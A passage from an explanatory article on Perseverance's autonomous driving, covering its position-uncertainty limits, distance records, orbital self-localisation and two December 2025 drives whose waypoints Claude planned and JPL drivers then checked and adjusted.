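The rover could photograph the Sun once per leg to correct its heading. A one-degree heading error puts the rover about 2 metres off course after 120 metres and nearly 9 metres after 500. When the drivers had recent images of the ground around the rover, they usually chose the first part of the path themselves, up to about 30 metres.

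### The go or no-go review

At the start of each planning shift, an analyst on Earth reviewed the latest driving data and decided whether the rover could continue. The analyst looked for faults and warnings, checked that all six wheels were on the ground, and examined the final images and height map for hazards near or under the rover. If time allowed, the analyst also looked for high slip, poor visual odometry and unexplained detours during the drive.

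Rankin and colleagues report only one "no-go" for driving. On sol 390, an unknown software bug restarted the rover's computer mid-drive, and some information about the rover's state was lost. The rover did not drive for the next four sols. It also missed one sol of driving because of a fault in a software tool on Earth and two because of the planning schedule. None of these seven missed sols was due to the terrain, so tests of the driving software alone would not have revealed the failure that stopped the rover for longest.

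The team loosened this review for the last three sols, 407 to 409. Data from each drive arrived too late for the next planning shift, so the drivers re-sent the previous commands with extra waypoints at the end. The rover kept track of which leg it had reached and continued from there. The team planned sol 408 without results from sol 407, and planned sol 409 with results from sol 407 but not from sol 408.

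The rover covered 699.9 metres in those three sols, a record for driving without human review of its latest position. The drivers could allow this because the other limits were still in place. If ENav had found no safe path, the rover would have stopped, and the next set of commands would have been of little use but probably harmless.

### The stop on sol 385

On sol 383, the rover began a three-sol weekend drive that led through a narrow corridor between two keep-out zones. It drove 241 metres on the first sol and 215 metres on the second. On sol 385, the drive ended after another 14 metres because ENav could not find a path guaranteed to stay out of both zones.

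By then the uncertainty was 26.91 metres, enough to close any gap narrower than about 54 metres. The rover had driven 470 metres since people last located it, and 5% of that is 23.5 metres. Failed visual odometry over about 8 metres of the route would account for the rest, although the software may also have used a growth rate slightly above 5%.

The two accounts give different reasons for the zones, though both could be true of the same place. Rankin and colleagues say the zones covered the rims of two craters, to keep the rover from driving down into one, while Verma and colleagues describe very sandy areas.

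The drivers had expected the stop. They used new images to locate the rover again, check where the crater rims were and reset the uncertainty in its position to zero. The rover drove 245 metres on sol 386, so it had lost most of one sol's driving to the stop.

The stop shows that the limit worked as designed, but not that it prevented an accident. In principle, visual odometry can keep position error to about 2% of the distance, which would be about 9 metres here. The corridor might well have been safe to enter on sol 385, but the rover had no way to confirm that.

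### The ripples beside the route

The planners had worried about a few small sand ripples near the route, partly because the team had not tried letting the rover drive itself around and through such ripples before. ENav steered around some of them, and the rover drove over others with insignificant slip. Letting the rover drive itself through areas of small ripples gave it a more direct route.

The software avoided some ripples because they hid the ground behind them and left gaps in the height map, not because it had learned to recognise sand. A low ripple of soft sand that hid no ground would have passed the same check. Like Opportunity's crossings before Purgatory, the result is evidence only about small ripples. Perseverance was still better protected than Opportunity, because it measured its actual motion with visual odometry throughout its self-driving instead of only at occasional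 slip checks.

### The record since 2022

Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance's software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year (687 Earth days). Opportunity's software had evaluated 2.4 km in 14 years. By December 2025, Perseverance had driven almost 40 km, more than 90% of it autonomously. On 19 June 2025, it set a record of 411.7 metres in one Martian day.

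On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's total of 45.16 km, the previous record for distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) again puts the share of its driving that the software evaluated at over 90%. "Evaluated" is broader than "planned" because it can include stretches where the software checked the terrain but people had chosen the path.

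People selected the ground on which these figures were recorded. If operators send a rover around places like Séítah and mark the sand along the way, a high share of self-driving partly reflects how well they chose the route. Perseverance's record, like Ingenuity's, is therefore evidence about the machine and its operators together.

Some later drives crossed much harder ground. In the summer of 2023, the team sent Perseverance through Snowdrift Peak, a field of boulders about half a kilometre wide, because going around would have taken weeks. The rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, and JPL attributes much of the extra distance to rocks not visible in the orbital images. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving, at about 127 metres per sol, compared with 211 metres per sol in the Rapid Traverse Campaign. The dense rocks slowed the rover but did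 not stop it, as the simulations of ENav on complex terrain would suggest.

The team also changed its limits as the terrain changed. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the climb up and over the crater's rim between September 2024 and December 2025, when the team allowed the rover to tilt and slip more on steep, fractured slopes.

### Locating the rover without help from Earth

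Perseverance can now find its own position on an orbital map. It first did so in regular operations on 2 February 2026 and again on 16 February, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The calculation takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 cm. Before that, people had to compare the rover's images with the map after each drive, which could take a day or more. On long drives, the estimated position could be wrong by up to 35 metres, and the rover sometimes stopped early in case it was too close to a hazard.

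The rover takes a panorama and converts it into an overhead picture of the ground at the same scale as the map. For each pixel, the software records how its brightness compares with that of the eight pixels around it. It then slides the picture across the map to find where these patterns match best, and compares the height of the ground in a similar way. Haze or a different camera can make a whole image paler, but usually doesn't change which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter, so the patterns still match.

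A wrong match would be more dangerous than no match. When its position is uncertain, the rover enlarges the keep-out zones and may stop, but a wrong match would make it shrink them again, and it could then drive into the sand they were meant to cover. Verma and colleagues say that earlier methods were usually accurate but occasionally produced large errors, which kept missions from relying on them.

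They tested the new method on 264 panoramas from the mission's first two and a half years, including dunes and plains with few features. In 99% of cases, the result was within 0.93 metres of the position human experts had found, and there were no large errors. The method runs on a fast commercial processor that once relayed messages to Ingenuity. Because this processor has little protection from radiation, the software calculates the position more than once, and one of the rover's main computers rejects the answer if the results differ or fail other checks.

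The team introduced the method in stages. In July 2023 it ran deliberately faulty programs on the processor to make sure they could not disrupt the rest of the rover. In September it ran the method on Mars with old images but did not use the result to update the rover's position. It also planned to do the same with new images.

The new ability removes the limit that stopped the rover on sol 385. If the rover had located itself at the end of the previous sol, it would have approached the corridor with almost no uncertainty about its position, instead of about 23 metres or more. JPL says the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth, but this refers only to the limit from position error. People still have to mark the sand. To save space, the version that Verma and colleagues describe stores a map of only the ground within 100 metres of the planned route. Glare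 also still restricts the driving day. In October 2026, Mark Maimone, a deputy leader of the robotic operations team, said the rover parks by mid-afternoon if it is heading towards the Sun.

### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic that can analyse images. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that Claude used high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints.

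Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and advice from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through the rover simulation JPL uses every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. The simulation could expose a badly written command or a path over a steep slope, but it would be less reliable for soft sand because it can only use what people know about the ground.

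The drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. One section ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely. JPL's article describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is true only of the first draft.

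Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, with ENav still steering it around obstacles between the waypoints. The arrangement resembles MLNav, in that Claude proposed the route and a fixed safety check could still reject paths. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a large rock, the rover would have gone around the rock or stopped, but ENav's check of the ground's shape would not have stopped it from following a route across smooth, soft sand. The drivers' correction therefore dealt with the kind of hazard that the rover most depends on people to catch.

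The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives are very weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. It is also unclear how much of the success was due to Claude's waypoints and how much to the drivers and ENav. A more informative test would compare many unedited routes from Claude with routes drivers planned for the same ground, and count how often each kind of route crossed a hazard visible only from the surface.

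JPL does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since then. In October 2026, it still said that rover planners on Earth set the waypoints.
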